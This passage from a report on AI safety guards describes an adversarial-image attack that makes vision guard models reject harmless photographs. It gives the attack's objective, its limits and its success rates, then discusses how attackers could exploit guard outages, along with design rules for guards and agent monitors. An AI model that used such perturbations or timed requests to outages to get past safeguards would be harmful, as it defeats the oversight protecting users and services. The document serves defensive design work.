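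3. A program makes small changes to the pixels of a harmless photograph so that its list becomes more like those of the unsafe images.
4. The program also shows the altered photograph to the guard with a sample question and calculates which changes would make the answer "unsafe" more likely.
5. It repeats this 2,000 times, without ever changing a colour value by more than 16 of its 255 steps, or about 6%.

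The program minimises −log P + λD, where P is the probability that the guard answers "unsafe", D becomes smaller as the photograph's list gets closer to those of the unsafe images, and λ sets the weight given to D. The attack succeeds much more often when the unsafe images are varied. Its success rate was 38% with one unsafe image and 85% with 100.

The researchers took 100 photographs from each of two public collections, TextVQA and VQAv2. They tested each altered photograph with ten realistic requests that the program had not used to alter it.

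| Guard model | Altered TextVQA photographs rejected | Altered VQAv2 photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 85.9% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 75.6% | 77.2% |

The guards rejected at most 0.4% of the unaltered photographs. But the researchers had already replaced the requests that caused false positives on those photographs, so the low rate does not show that the guards rarely make mistakes.

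The attacker could also choose which violation a photograph was flagged for. When the program used only images of one type, Llama Guard labelled 80.6% of the altered photographs as violent crime. This would matter most on a service that suspends users for serious violations.

Ordinary image processing gave little protection. In a test with a smaller limit on the changes, compressing the photographs as JPEG files reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their measure of visible difference was 0.31 at the larger limit and 0.21 at the smaller one. An attentive user might notice something odd about some of the pictures.

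The main limitation is that the attacker needs the guard's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies that build their own guards usually keep them secret. When photographs were altered to make one guard reject them, the other guards rejected them in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases. The researchers note that this limited effect on other guards would suit an attacker who wanted to disrupt a competitor without harming their own service.

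Using two different guards could help or hurt, depending on how the service combines them. If either guard can block a request on its own, an attacker needs to fool only the easier one. If both must agree to block a request, a photograph made to fool one guard would almost never cause a rejection, but the service would also let through any harmful request that one guard missed. An attacker with the weights of both guards could probably design a photograph that fools both.

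The study does not show how much disruption such an attack would cause in practice. A few altered landscapes among millions of pictures online would block very few requests. The attack would be more serious if the altered picture were a company's logo or a popular template, or if the service sent the whole conversation to the guard with every new message, so that one picture blocked every later message.

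### When the guard is down

A service also needs a rule for what happens when the guard returns no answer. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and its guard is down 0.1% of the time, or about 86 seconds a day. In that time, 10,000 requests arrive. Suppose also that one request in 1,000 is harmful and a working guard catches 90% of those.

| Each day, while the guard is down | Fail open | Fail closed |
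|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 9,990 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 0 |

Failing closed is better here only if letting one harmful request through does more damage than refusing about 1,000 harmless ones. For a homework chatbot, one harmful request probably does less damage than that. The guard already misses about 1,000 harmful requests a day when it is working, so failing open adds only 1% to that number.

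This assumes that harmful requests arrive at random. Attackers who can detect or cause a guard failure will send their requests while the guard is down. If all of the day's 10,000 harmful requests came in during those 86 seconds, they would all get through, ten times as many as on a normal day. A service that fails open therefore needs its outages to be hard to predict and hard to provoke. If the service fails closed instead, anyone who can disable the guard can shut down the service.

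The length of each outage matters as well as the total downtime. Being down 0.1% of the time could mean 86 seconds of refusals a day, or a single failure each year that lasts almost nine hours and affects about 3.65 million requests. Most customers would not notice the 86 seconds, especially if the application retried automatically, but they would lose a working day to the nine-hour failure.

Failing closed is right when a mistake would be severe or irreversible, such as when an agent can transfer money or delete records, or when someone asks for help with a biological weapon. Failing open is right when the possible harm is small and people depend on the answer. A nurse looking up a drug dose may be worse off with no answer than with an unchecked one. Many services need both rules. While the safeguard is down, an agent could keep reading and summarising documents but hold every payment.

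Under OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, staff have to pause the activity unless they can show that nothing is wrong. The rule therefore fails closed, but with a delay. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the problem, and staff then have 30 minutes to investigate, so the activity could continue for an hour after detection. The Witty worm reached most of its targets in less time than that. For actions that cannot be undone, a check that can block the action beforehand is safer than an alert afterwards.

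### Six design rules

A guard should return a verdict and leave other software to act on it. Microsoft Defender's power to delete and repair files let attackers use it against the computers it protected, and LiteLLM's custom guardrails could run any program on the gateway. Some guards need to change text, for example to remove a card number from a prompt. They could return the number's position instead of a rewritten prompt, and a simple program could then delete those characters. A hijacked guard could still remove the wrong words, but it could not insert a command.

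Software that opens complicated files should run in a sandbox with no network connection and no rights beyond reading the file. Symantec did the opposite by running its unpackers in the Windows kernel. A guardrail that checks PDFs can extract the text in a separate process and pass only that text to the classifier.

The guard should also hold as few secrets as possible. It should run separately from anything that holds the company's provider keys or publishing passwords, a precaution that LiteLLM's developers had not taken with Trivy. OpenAI has taken a similar step in its research systems by reducing standing privileges, which are rights a program holds even when it isn't using them.

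Any update that can change a safeguard's verdicts should go out in stages. CrowdStrike released new code in stages but sent new rules to all customers at once. For an AI guard, the equivalent of new rules may include a new threshold, a changed list of forbidden topics or a rewritten instruction to the guard model. Developers can first run the new version alongside the old one without letting it block anything, and compare their verdicts on the same requests. This finds statistical errors much faster than waiting for complaints.

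People must be able to repair a safeguard without going through it. In 2010 a faulty McAfee signature file cut off the network connection needed to repair it. A company could face the same problem if it used an AI agent to fix its systems and a faulty safeguard rejected all the agent's requests. Engineers need a way to access the systems that bypasses the safeguard, and a saved copy of its last working version. This will matter more if OpenAI is right that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

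Finally, the operator should keep records of the guard's version, verdicts, outages and every change to its settings, on a system that the guard cannot alter. Attackers on Ivanti's gateways interfered with both the logs and the integrity checker. The records need not include the full text of every request, since that would create another store of secrets. Outsiders could also use the records to check whether a safeguard works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company oversees its agents, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

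### Whether fewer privileges mean weaker protection

Security vendors' main argument for kernel drivers is that they give security tools more visibility, and this applies to AI monitors too. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Lindsey expects, a monitor without access to their internal activity will miss more. A monitor that cannot block actions may also detect a theft only after the data is gone.

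The rules above mostly restrict what a safeguard can change, though, not what it can read. A probe can inspect every token without being able to change any. A small, separate program that accepts only one command, "pause", can handle stopping an agent. An intruder who took over the monitor could then interrupt work or hide an attack, but could not use the monitor to run code on other systems.

Operators can also restrict the agent's rights instead of expanding the monitor's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines monitoring with sandboxes and with safeguards that block requests. An agent in a sandbox with no internet connection has fewer ways to steal data, so its monitor has less to detect.

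This reply is weaker for secrecy, because a monitor that reads everything can leak it all even if it can't change anything. A sandbox does not help if an intruder can get data out through the monitor's own reports. As with any other security tool, operators have to judge whether each extra kind of access prevents more harm than it adds. They can at least delete what the monitor has read as soon as it reaches a verdict, and keep only the cases that people need to investigate.
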